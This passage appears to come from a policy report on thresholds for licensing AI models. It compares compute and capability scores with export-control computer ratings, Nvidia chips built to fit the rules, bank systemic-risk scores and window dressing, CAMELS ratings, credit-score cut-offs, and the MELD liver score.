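| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
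| 1999 | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian ones |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit had to rise almost a thousandfold in ten years, roughly doubling each year, because ordinary computers kept exceeding it. By 2004, most new desktop computers had ratings of 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the 1992 limit. Intel now rates the Pentium Gold G5620, a budget desktop chip, at 218,000 MTOPS, which exceeds even the 2002 limit.

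### Following the market

Officials set the limit mostly by asking which computers they could still keep out of foreign hands. The rule published in the Federal Register (2000) justified 28,000 MTOPS as a "realistic and enforceable control level" because computers up to that speed were widely available. The limit was slightly above the 26,000 MTOPS of an eight-processor machine that manufacturers expected to sell early the next year.

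GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a review by Congress's audit office, found that the government had barely considered what foreign armies could do with these computers. The law required the president's report to cover all military uses of computers at the new level. An earlier study for the Defense and Commerce Departments had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, including 47 between 20,000 and 28,000. The president's report mentioned 22 and didn't assess how any of them would affect national security.

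Raising the limit to follow the market made some sense, because a licence achieves little if the buyer can get the same machine elsewhere. But raising it didn't make the computers below it any less useful to a weapons designer. McLoughlin and Fergusson mention that engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer of only 958 MTOPS.

GAO's most serious criticism concerned clusters, which are groups of ordinary computers that work together over a network. People had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from parts that needed no licence, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000 MTOPS. Clusters were harder to run than supercomputers and unsuitable for some problems, so controls on single machines still had some value. But analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that ignoring clusters created "a false sense of security".

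The rating was also inaccurate. According to GAO, it depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and left out how fast the machine could fetch data from memory. Experts who met in 1997 found that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two.

### Why the measure lasted until 2006

A 1995 study for the government concluded that MTOPS was a poor basis for export controls. In 2000 and 2001, three more reviews, including GAO's, recommended abandoning it. In January 2001, President Bill Clinton said he supported ending the controls on these computers because there was no meaningful standard for them. But Congress had written the rating into law in 1997, so he kept it and advised the next administration to seek a repeal. The House of Representatives rejected a repeal in 2003 by 217 to 207.

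The same statute slowed changes to the thresholds. At first, a higher threshold for notifying the government of exports took effect only six months after the president had justified it to Congress. Officials also forgot some of the thresholds. The Export Administration Regulations' *Commerce Control List* (2001) still had a separate threshold of 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of a 1980s Intel 386 chip, for countries under anti-terrorism controls.

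Industry and government experts agreed on a replacement for the old rating in 2004, and the new one took effect in April 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, explains the reasons in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). It mainly wanted to control vector supercomputers, whose processors apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers at once. The old rating overstated cheap processors' capacity for scientific work by as much as a factor of two, because it included the operations on short numbers that they used for sound and video.

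The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is a processor's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, and W is its weight, 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The 2006 limit was 0.75, so a vector machine needed a licence above 0.83 trillion operations per second, while a machine with other processors needed one only above 2.5 trillion. The Bureau chose 0.3 as "a rough approximation" of how the two kinds of machine compared on a range of programs. That evidence gave the weights a better basis than most expert weights have, although the weights also set the licensing thresholds at the speeds the Bureau wanted.

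The formula for adjusted peak performance (APP) largely excludes clusters. *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2006) gives the example of a server with four processors that each perform 0.0052 trillion operations per second. Its APP is 4 × 0.3 × 0.0052 = 0.00624. A cluster of hundreds of these servers connected by Ethernet, the most common type of network, still has an APP of 0.00624. A Cray machine that joins 1,024 equally fast processors with its own special network has an APP of 1.6, more than twice the limit. The Bureau had accepted that it couldn't stop other countries from building ordinary clusters, and China already had some of the world's fastest.

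Officials also had to convert the old limits. For some of them, they looked for a chip whose CTP rating matched the old limit, calculated its APP and rounded up. The limit of 6 MTOPS became an APP of 0.00001, based on the Intel 386. A different chip with the same CTP rating could have produced a different new limit. Similarly, if an agency replaced its AI benchmarks, its new threshold could depend on which models it used to link the old and new scales.

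GAO found weaknesses in the government's reasoning before and after the change. Its *Export Controls* (2002) called for a more thorough analysis of the rise to 190,000 MTOPS, and its *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the case for the new limit didn't fully meet the law's requirements either. The government had adopted a better formula but still hadn't established which military uses the limit was supposed to prevent.

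### Chips made to fit the limits

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The main rule covered chips that met two conditions. A chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processed, had to be at least 4,800. The chip also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with 312 × 16 = 4,992 on the first measure and exactly 600 on the second.

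Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing speed as the A100 but escaped the rule by exchanging data at only 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia did the same with the H800, a version of the faster H100. Requiring both conditions works like taking the minimum of two scores, so a manufacturer can avoid the rule by lowering whichever one it can more easily give up.

In October 2023, the Bureau dropped the data-exchange condition, which brought both chips under the controls. It also added a measure of performance density, the processing score divided by the chip's area, so that manufacturers couldn't avoid the rule by selling the same power as several smaller chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a processing score of 2,368, just below a secondary limit of 2,400. The H20 was much slower at arithmetic than the H100 but had faster memory, which helps for running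 trained models. In April 2025, the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, and a few months later it agreed to grant licences for it.

Nvidia did this without cheating. It published accurate specifications, and the chips were weaker on the measures in the rules. A regulator can respond to this kind of design by revising the rules, but each revision took months, and customers could buy the chips in the meantime.

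### Lines for AI models

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 applied the computing threshold to training runs instead of machines. Developers had to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including their safety tests and protection against theft. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. The order didn't require a licence. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. According to Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, the first model above 10^26 was Grok 3, released the following month, so no model on the market had crossed the main threshold while the order was in force.

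The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP, but crossing it only creates a presumption that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The developer has to notify the European Commission and can try to rebut the presumption, but bears the burden of proving that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. A composite score might be useful in such a rebuttal, but developers would then have an incentive to score low.

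California, New York and Illinois have returned to a threshold of 10^26 training operations. Their strictest duties apply only to developers that also have annual revenue of about $500 million or more. New York's RAISE Act originally required the training compute to have cost at least $100 million and also covered distilled models, which learn from a stronger model's outputs. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, also uses the 10^26 threshold.

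The revenue test protects small companies, but revenue has little to do with danger. A start-up could raise $3 billion from investors, train a model above 10^26 and avoid the strictest duties because it had little revenue. Anthropic's June proposal would close this gap by also covering developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Even the compute figure depends on what is counted. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring it. Estimates usually include only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The EU also counts fine-tuning and the production of artificial training data. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 3 × 10^24 for the rest. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above the EU's threshold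 of 10^25, but the model would fall below it if only pre-training counted.

### How many models cross them

Developers rarely publish how much compute they used to train their best models, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the European compute threshold by June 2025. Maldonado cites Epoch AI's projection that roughly 30 notable models will exceed the American threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. She concludes that a threshold meant for a handful of systems will soon cover a couple of hundred.

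This growth occurred because the compute used for notable models increased by a factor of four to five each year between 2010 and May 2024, according to "The role of compute thresholds for AI governance". At that rate, setting the threshold ten times as high gives lawmakers only about a year and a half before the leading models reach it.

One remedy is to define the threshold by rank, as some experts suggested to GAO in 2000. They proposed requiring licences for computers fast enough to join the published list of the world's 500 most powerful, which would have kept the number of covered machines roughly constant without any new rule. But a dangerous model could fall in rank without becoming any safer, and the "state-of-the-art" criterion in the current American framework has the same fault.

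### The case for counting compute

The main advantage of compute is that a developer can calculate it before spending money on a training run. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (word fragments), and then by six. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold and below the American one.

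An inspector could also check the figure using the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. If 20,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations per second, and they run for 90 days at 40% of that speed, they perform about 6.2 × 10^25 operations. Hiding a much larger run would be much harder than making a model do badly on a test, because the developer would have to falsify records of chips, time and electricity, some of which other companies hold.

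Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold exempts universities, individual researchers and most small companies without anyone having to examine their models. Compute has also predicted capability fairly well. In Ren and colleagues' 2024 data, training compute predicted hazardous knowledge about as well as a general capability score did. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler concluded in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that no other available measure was as suitable for an initial screening of models.

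### The case against it

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. One reason is that training algorithms improve. "The role of compute thresholds for AI governance" cites estimates that these improvements have the same effect as doubling the compute used for training every nine months. At that rate, a dangerous ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take half as much in nine months and a tenth as much in two and a half years. The estimates are a few years old, and faster progress would shorten those times.

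The line would have to fall by half every nine months to keep covering the same dangerous ability, but rise four- or fivefold every year to keep covering the same small number of leading models. No single number can do both, and complaints that too many models are covered will push lawmakers towards raising it. The old computer limits went up for a similar reason, as more machines passed them.

Distillation, which trains a small model on a large one's answers, lets developers avoid the compute threshold more directly. The small model can gain much of the large one's ability at a fraction of the cost. Maldonado lists other ways to get a cheaper model from an expensive one, such as pruning, which removes the less useful parts. A law could add the large model's compute to the small one's total, but that would be hard to enforce if different companies made the two models. New York has dropped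 its provision on distilled models.

Reasoning models also do much of their computation after training, when they answer a question. A company can run the same model on a question for a few seconds or several hours, and its training compute is the same either way. This mattered much less when Biden signed his order than it does now.

Finally, abilities can appear suddenly. Early versions of GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic, but performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for nearly correct answers. But regulators often care about all-or-nothing outcomes, such as whether an exploit gets into a network. So even if compute predicts average progress well, it may give little warning of a particular dangerous ability.

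### Is a rough filter good enough?

Supporters of compute thresholds accept many of these criticisms. They reply that compute should only select models for examination, and that the results should determine what the developer has to do. "The role of compute thresholds for AI governance" calls compute a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny, and Heim and Koessler take the same position.

This is a good answer to complaints about false alarms, because a false alarm then means only some extra tests for the developer. It is less convincing where crossing the computing threshold itself triggers lasting legal duties. Maldonado describes the risk frameworks, audits and reports required of covered developers as a "compliance tax". The European right of rebuttal at least gives developers a way to avoid such duties, which the American state definitions lack.

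The reply is much weaker when it comes to misses. If a dangerous model is trained with so little computing power that it stays below the line, nobody examines it, so even a good examination can't correct the mistake. A filter therefore has to be set low enough to leave a margin. By the nine-month estimate, the European line would still catch an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today for another two and a half years, whereas the American line would begin to miss it almost at once. The lower line would cause many more false alarms, but that is probably acceptable if the first examination is short.

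The margin also runs out, so the law needs an easy way to change the number. The AI Act lets the Commission amend its thresholds, for example when algorithms or hardware become more efficient. California's law requires only an annual reassessment. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and recommend that lawmakers allow for replacing the measure as well as the number. The 1997 export statute had no easy way to do that, and officials had to use a discredited rating for years.

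### What a capability score would change

Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. A capability score would be one way to do this, and it would solve two of the problems with compute. If a distilled model and the large model it learned from perform equally well on the tests, they get the same score, however much compute each took to train. And because testers can run a model for as long as a real user could, the score can reflect computation done after training.

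Nobody can know a model's capability score before the model exists. Developers can forecast the general quality of a model's predictions from its compute and data, but they are much worse at forecasting particular abilities. They can test unfinished versions during training, although later fine-tuning and better tools may add abilities those versions lacked. A developer could spend a year and several billion dollars before finding out that it needed a licence. By then, its employees could already be using the model, and thieves could try to steal it. If lawmakers want notice before a training run, or the power to stop one, they need a measure that doesn't depend on the finished model, such as compute. They could still use capability tests before release.

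A capability score is also harder to audit than computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted a computer rating that was "easy to complete, independent of software, subject to governmental audit". An AI model is software, and its results change with the instructions, tools and time that testers give it. GAO recorded a similar objection to using a speed benchmark for export controls, because the result would change with the operating system, which the exporter might not know. Industry representatives also expected designers to find ways around any particular benchmark.

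A threshold for single models could also bring back the problem with clusters, because it would not cover a customer who runs hundreds of weaker models as a team or makes many cheap attempts at the same attack. Testers could examine teams of agents, but they would have to guess how large a team an attacker could afford.

Officials would also face the same pressure to follow the market. Downloadable models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four months in general ability. So soon after a closed model first needed a licence, people could download a model with the same score, and closed developers would ask why they still had to apply. The government might have a good answer, for example that widespread access had made the danger worse, or it might decide that the licence no longer prevented anything. It would need evidence about the harm to choose between these positions. GAO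 repeatedly asked for that analysis of the computer limits, but it was never done.

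## What happened when bank regulators acted on composite scores?

The score that regulators use for the world's largest banks is closer to a licensing score than any computing threshold is. It combines 13 indicators into one number, and a higher number brings heavier legal duties. The Basel Committee, an international group of central banks and supervisors, designed it after the 2008 financial crisis, when governments rescued banks because they feared the damage from a collapse. Regulators use the score to identify "global systemically important banks" (G-SIBs), which must hold extra capital. Capital is the shareholders' stake in the bank, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to.

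### How the bank score works

According to the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, the score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail. It has five categories, each weighted 20%. A bank's score on each indicator is its share of the total for a large sample of banks, in hundredths of a percent, so a bank with 3% of the total gets 300 points.

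The table shows an invented bank.

| Category | Indicators | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 170 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and liabilities abroad | 100 |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to and borrowing from other financial firms, securities issued | 120 |
| Substitutability | Assets held for clients, payments, underwriting, trading volume | 1,000, capped at 500 |
| Complexity | Derivatives, hard-to-value assets, securities held for trading or sale | 280 |

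The bank has 6% of the sample's derivatives, 1.4% of its hard-to-value assets and 1% of its trading securities. Its three complexity indicators are therefore 600, 140 and 100, which average 280. Its total score is (170 + 100 + 120 + 500 + 280) / 5 = 234. A bank that scores 130 or more is a G-SIB, and each higher band of 100 points, called a bucket, requires more capital.

| Score | Extra capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets |
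|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% |
| 230–329 | 1.5% |
| 330–429 | 2.0% |
| 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 530–629 | 3.5% |

A bank's risk-weighted assets are the total of its assets, with risky loans counted more heavily than safe ones. If the invented bank has €800 billion of them, it must hold an extra €12 billion of capital because of its score of 234.

Without the cap on substitutability, the bank would score 334 and need €16 billion. The Basel Committee introduced the cap because it found in 2013 that this category affected the scores of banks that dominate payments and custody (looking after clients' assets) more than intended. Paruolo and colleagues had found the same gap between stated weight and real influence in other indices. The cap is a crude fix, because a bank that has reached 500 points can take over more of the world's payments without raising its score. The Committee said it would look for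 a way to replace the cap. The news site Risk.net later reported in *Substitutability cap spares JPM, Citi higher Basel G-Sib surcharges* that the review had stalled and that the world's largest bank had benefited from the cap for ten years in a row.

The list of global systemically important banks changes slowly. In November 2026 it had the same 29 banks as the year before, and only two had moved to another bucket, according to *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布，5家国有大行组别不变* (亓, 2026). JPMorgan was alone in the fourth bucket, and the fifth was empty.

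### Smaller banks on 31 December

Most of the indicators record a bank's position only on the last day of its financial year. A bank can lower its score by shrinking for a few days and growing again in January, a practice regulators call window dressing. The invented bank's score is only four points above the boundary at 230. If the bank cuts its derivatives by 13.4% and nothing else changes, its score rounds to 229, and it needs €4 billion less capital.

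That percentage comes from the Federal Reserve. Berry, Khan and Rezende (2020), in *How Do U.S. Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Their Capital Surcharges?*, tested whether the indicators of the eight American G-SIBs fell by more in the fourth quarter than those of 20 other large banks, which had no surcharge to avoid. Only the face value of derivatives did so by a statistically significant amount, falling 13.4% relative to the other banks. They used data going back to 1996 to compare the pattern before and after the surcharge began in 2016. After it began, G-SIBs' interest-rate swaps fell by an extra 10.4% at year-end, and their forward contracts by an extra 24.3%.

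Derivatives are easy to cut because a bank can replace several offsetting contracts with one smaller contract that carries the same market risk. Having fewer contracts may make the bank a little simpler to wind up. But if the contracts return in January, the bank has changed its score without lasting benefit to anyone else.

European banks used more methods. *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?* (Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik, 2021) uses confidential quarterly data on 166 banks from 2014 to 2020 to estimate each bank's score between the official dates. Scores fell at year end by about 5 points for banks in general, by about 4 more for banks that report to the Basel Committee, and by a further 12 for G-SIBs. Some G-SIBs' scores fell by more than 70 points. An earlier study by Markus Behn and colleagues, with about half as many banks, found fairly similar falls of 3 points for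 reporting banks and 8 more for G-SIBs.

On these estimates, up to 13 banks escaped tougher requirements in at least one year. Three stayed off the G-SIB list and ten landed in a lower bucket. Together they saved about €31 billion of capital a year. The count is uncertain because a bank's score depends on what every other bank does, and Garcia and colleagues could not observe banks outside the European Union. When they assumed that those banks had also shrunk sharply, and used estimated scores throughout, the count fell to five.

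Banks might shrink in December for other reasons, such as taxes, levies or quiet markets. Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, used the bucket boundaries to separate these reasons from the effect of the score. A bank just below a boundary has much more to gain from shrinking than a bank in the middle of a bucket, while taxes and quiet markets affect both. Their data covered 70 banks in 16 jurisdictions from 2010 to 2022. The two groups behaved alike before the surcharge, but afterwards the banks just below a boundary cut their derivatives significantly more.

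Naylor and colleagues attribute about half of the year-end fall in derivatives, or around €30 trillion in face value, to the score. The distortion was large even though the derivatives indicator has a weight of only 6.67%. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict this, because derivatives are cheap to cut. The results for repos, a form of short-term secured borrowing, were less robust. *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework*, a shorter account by Naylor, Corrias and Welz, adds that banks seem to manage their scores even though they can't know them exactly in advance, by aiming for a safety margin below the boundary.

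*Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*, by Kamil Pliszka and Carina Schlam of Germany's central bank, found that global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) cut the relevant exposures roughly twice as much as other banks did and reversed the cuts early the next year.

The industry disputes the evidence. GFMA, IIF and ISDA, three financial trade associations, told the Basel Committee that its plans did not rest on "robust evidence of such behaviour". The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, wrote that temporary changes, "if any, have been minor". That is a fair description of the average bank, since 20 points is a fifth of a bucket. It is less convincing for banks close to a boundary, which cut most and for which a few points decide the bucket.

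### Averages, narrower bands and drifting weights

The obvious remedy is to measure banks throughout the year. The Basel Committee called window dressing "unacceptable" in 2018, and in March 2024 it consulted on using yearly averages. On 16 October 2026, the Basel Committee (2026) published final amendments against the practice and opened a consultation on the wider methodology. The new rule took eight years even though it required no new way of measuring a bank.

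American regulators proposed their own changes in March. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) would make G-SIBs report daily averages for items that are easy to adjust, such as derivatives, and monthly averages for items that are harder to move or more expensive to track. It would also narrow the bands in the American version of the score from 100 points to 20, because banks' scores tend to cluster just below the top of a band, especially at year end. At present, a rise from 229 to 230 points raises the surcharge from 1.0% to 1.5%. Under the proposal, the same rise would take it from 1.2% to 1.3%, so banks would still gain from a lower score, but much less from any single point.

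A licence is harder to soften in this way because a developer either needs permission or doesn't, while a capital requirement can rise by a tenth of a percentage point. An agency could still attach graded duties, such as more testing, to higher bands of a capability score and keep the power to refuse a release separate.

The American score also has a problem with its weights. Large American banks calculate two scores, the international one and a domestic one, and the higher surcharge applies. The international score measures each bank against the global total, so it can rise when other banks shrink. The Federal Reserve wanted a more predictable score, so it based the domestic one on fixed multipliers, set mostly with data from 2012 and 2013. A bank's domestic score depends only on its own figures, but it rises with inflation and economic growth. Between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024,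 the eight banks' domestic scores rose by 18% in total while their international scores fell by 3%. An agency that froze the difficulties and slopes of a capability index would face the same choice between a stable target and an accurate one.

The Federal Reserve now proposes to divide most of the multipliers by 1.2 and then adjust them every year for economic growth. Campbell, Flowers and colleagues, in *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal*, argue that this would only partly undo the drift. The Financial Services Forum published the paper, and its members would hold less capital if regulators agreed. Walker (2026), in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*, reported that as of early December the gap between the two systems was the widest on record, with six American banks facing higher surcharges at home than under the international rules.

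One category in the domestic score was flawed from the start. It replaces substitutability and measures short-term funding from other financial firms and large investors, which can disappear in a panic. Officials meant it to account for 20% of the total, but they had little data when they set the multiplier, and it has accounted for about 30% ever since. The formula also divides this funding by risk-weighted assets, so a bank can lower its score by adding risky assets, without reducing the funding. The proposal would correct both faults, more than ten years after the rule took effect.

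### CAMELS, a composite without a formula

American bank examiners have used a very different kind of composite since 1979. It is called CAMELS after its six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (the ability to pay out cash when customers want it) and sensitivity to market risk, which regulators added in 1996. Examiners rate each component from 1, the best, to 5, then give the bank a composite rating on the same scale.

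The agencies' rating policy states that the composite is not an average of the component ratings and tells examiners to give special consideration to management. Two banks with the same six component ratings could therefore receive different composites if examiners thought one bank's weakness was under control and the other's was about to spread. This flexibility lets examiners account for interactions that no fixed set of weights would capture, but it also makes the composite harder to predict and, because the ratings are confidential, harder for outsiders to check.

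The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which guarantees deposits, puts banks with a composite score of 4 or 5 on its list of problem banks. To count as "well managed", a bank needs a 1 or 2 both overall and for management. A group that owns banks can expand freely into businesses such as insurance and securities dealing only if it and its banks all meet that standard. If the group loses that status, it has to agree a plan with the Federal Reserve and can face limits on acquisitions. Regulators may eventually make it sell its banks or give up the other businesses.

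A bank with a management rating of 3 can't hold this status, however strong its capital. The rule is therefore only partly compensatory. Examiners may let strength in one area offset weakness in another when they set the composite, but the management rating also has to pass on its own.

The FDIC uses a weighted average of component ratings for one purpose, setting the price of deposit insurance. Capital and management count for 25% each, asset quality for 20%, and the other three components for 10% each. A bank with a 3 for management and a 2 for everything else averages 2.25 and pays a slightly higher premium than a bank with straight 2s. It also loses its "well managed" status because of the 3. Regulators thus average the ratings to set a price, but apply a separate minimum when deciding whether a bank may expand. An error in a premium costs a bank some money, which is easier to correct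 than a wrongly granted permission.

### The ratings of Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers withdrew more than $40 billion. It had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose, and most of its deposits exceeded the federal insurance limit. The Federal Reserve's review, published that April, made the bank's confidential ratings public.

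Examiners had given the bank a satisfactory composite rating of 2 for years, including while its assets tripled between 2019 and 2021. In the summer of 2022 they lowered its management rating to 3. They also rated the holding company's governance and controls deficient, and the group lost its "well managed" status. But the bank kept a satisfactory rating for sensitivity to market risk, the component closest to the cause of its failure. Examiners had noticed weaknesses in how it measured interest-rate risk and planned to lower that rating, but the bank failed before they finished.

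The component ratings were more informative than the composite, but they were still late. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks had. The review concluded that supervisors did not fully appreciate the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and that when they did find problems, they did not make the bank fix them quickly enough. A better way of combining the ratings would have done little to correct either failure.

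The systemic score also failed to flag Silicon Valley Bank, which was far too small and too domestic to be a G-SIB. The American authorities still used an emergency exception for systemic risk to protect all its depositors, because they feared the panic would spread. The score measured how large and connected the bank was, but had no indicator for how many other banks had similar losses and similarly nervous customers.

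### Can a well-managed bank have a deficient grade?

The Federal Reserve rates the largest bank holding companies, generally those with at least $100 billion in assets, under a separate system introduced in 2018. The system has three components (capital, liquidity, and governance and controls) and no composite grade. Each component is graded "broadly meets expectations", "conditionally meets expectations", "deficient-1" or the more serious "deficient-2". Until recently, a company lost its "well managed" status if it received either deficient grade on any component, whatever its other grades.

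In November 2025 the Federal Reserve relaxed this rule. A company can now have one deficient-1 grade and still count as well managed, as long as its other two components at least conditionally meet expectations. A company with two deficient-1 grades, or one deficient-2, still loses that status. The change also removed the presumption that a deficient-1 grade should lead to an enforcement action.

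Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, had argued that the ratings no longer matched the banks' condition. In the first half of 2024, about two thirds of the large companies had an unsatisfactory rating, although the vast majority met expectations for capital and liquidity. An unsatisfactory rating does little to identify the companies in trouble when most companies have one. Supporters of the change also thought it unreasonable that a single weakness, perhaps in record-keeping, could stop a financially strong company from making an acquisition.

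Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who had led the review of Silicon Valley Bank, voted against the change. Opponents argued that strong capital today is a poor reason to overlook weak governance, which often comes before financial losses. They also argued that companies would have less incentive to fix a deficiency that no longer had consequences for them. Silicon Valley Bank's holding company had only one deficient component in 2022. Under the new rule, the holding company would not have lost its status because of that grade alone, though the bank's own management rating of 3 would still have restricted the group.

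Both arguments depend on what a deficient grade means. If examiners give one for minor paperwork problems, requiring every component to pass produces many false alarms. If they reserve it for problems that could make a bank fail, letting two good grades offset it is dangerous. The Federal Reserve could have reduced false alarms by tightening the definition of "deficient" and keeping the rule. An AI agency that set minimum standards for safeguards would probably face the same pressure once well-known companies began to fail them, and it too could either tighten its definition of failure or let good grades offset a failing one.

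### Loans just above 620

Lenders reacted to another threshold in a way regulators had not planned. An American credit score summarises a person's borrowing history in one number, usually between 300 and 850, and a higher number means a lower expected risk of default. In the 1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages, issued guidance that singled out a score of 620. Loans to borrowers who score 619 and 621 should default at nearly the same rate.

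Benjamin Keys, Tanmoy Mukherjee, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig found otherwise in a 2010 paper, *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* They studied subprime mortgages from 2001 to 2006 that lenders had bundled and sold to investors, a practice called securitisation. Among loans with little documentation of the borrower's income, roughly twice as many were sold just above a credit score of 620 as just below it. The loans just above 620 also defaulted about 10% to 25% more often, even though the borrowers had slightly better scores. If 8% of the loans just below 620 defaulted, that would mean 8.8% to 10% of those just above it did.

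Keys and colleagues blamed the ease of selling loans above 620. A lender who expected to sell a loan within weeks had little reason to ask about things the score left out, such as whether the borrower's job was secure. Below 620, the lender was more likely to have to keep the loan and checked more carefully.

Ryan Bubb and Alex Kaufman offered a rival explanation in 2014. They argued that lenders had adopted 620 as a rule for their own checks because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had advised them to look harder at applicants below it. The extra checks weeded out bad loans below the line whether or not the lender meant to sell them. To separate the two explanations, Bubb and Kaufman looked at mortgages too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, where the share of loans sold did not jump at 620. Lending and defaults still jumped at that score. If easy selling had caused the jump in defaults,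 these mortgages should not have shown it.

That is strong evidence against reading the jump as proof that securitisation made lenders careless, although securitisation may have done so in other ways. More importantly for a licensing score, both papers hold that lenders took less care on the side of the line that the score marked as safer, and that loans just on that side turned out worse than loans just across it. An AI agency could produce the same pattern if models just below its threshold received hardly any testing. Those models might then do more harm than slightly more capable ones that specialists had examined. Spot checks below the threshold would reduce this danger and show the agency whether the threshold was in the right place.

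### What made the bank scores workable

Regulators were able to keep using these scores despite their faults partly because they had good data. Most of the systemic score comes from accounts that banks keep for other reasons and that outside auditors check. A derivative or an interbank loan also has another party, whose records should match. The Basel Committee publishes the thresholds, the global totals and the banks' indicators, so anyone can recalculate a score. This openness helps banks manage their scores, but it also let researchers show how much banks were doing so. An AI benchmark result has no second party with matching records, and a developer's own test logs may be the only evidence of how it obtained the result.

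The largest banks also have teams of examiners assigned to them year-round, who can read internal reports, question managers and follow up on odd figures. Examiners found many of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses this way before the ratings reflected them. A one-week test of a finished model gives an agency much less information.

Banks can appeal their examination ratings through an independent internal process that a 1994 federal law requires each banking agency to have. They rarely do, and some complain that the officials who hear appeals are too close to the examiners. But a bank at least knows its rating and the reasons for it, while a developer that fails a classified benchmark may not know its score or why it failed.

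Finally, supervisors can override the score. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* notes that their judgement may put a bank in a bucket that doesn't match its score. They may do this only in exceptional cases, with documented evidence, and only because of the damage the bank's failure would do, not because they think it is badly run. To guard against favouritism, the rules require a stronger justification from a home supervisor that wants a lower requirement for its own bank than from one that wants a higher requirement, and the reverse applies to foreign supervisors. An AI agency could likewise demand more evidence from a government that wants to exempt its own country's developer than from one that wants to examine it more closely.

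## What happened when health authorities acted on composite scores?

The score that ranks American patients for a liver transplant is probably the best argument for letting a composite decide something important. Doctors built it from records of deaths from liver disease, and patients waiting for a liver die often enough to give many chances to check it. Bank regulators have had few chances to check whether their systemic score picks out the right banks, because very large banks seldom fail.

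### A score fitted to deaths

The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) originally combined three blood tests. Creatinine rises when the kidneys fail, bilirubin rises when the liver stops clearing waste, and the INR shows how slowly the blood clots. *Comparison of Mortality Prediction Between the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease-3.0 (MELD-3.0)* gives the formula, in which ln is the natural logarithm:

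MELD = 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.20 × ln(INR) + 6.43

Results below 1 count as 1, and creatinine above 4 counts as 4. A patient with a creatinine of 2, a bilirubin of 3 and an INR of 1.5 scores about 22. Scores on the waiting list run from 6 to 40, and patients with higher scores get priority.

MELD's weights were estimated from patient deaths, so nobody had to decide whether kidney function matters more than clotting. The score dates from 2000, when Michael Malinchoc and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic wanted to predict short-term mortality after a procedure that relieves pressure in the liver's veins. They had records of 231 patients who had undergone it. They assumed that each patient's risk of dying at any moment was a common baseline multiplied by a factor that depended on the test results, and looked for the weights that best explained who had died and when. MELD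 multiplies those weights by ten, so ten extra points mean about 2.7 times the risk. Doubling a patient's creatinine adds 6.6 points and nearly doubles the risk.

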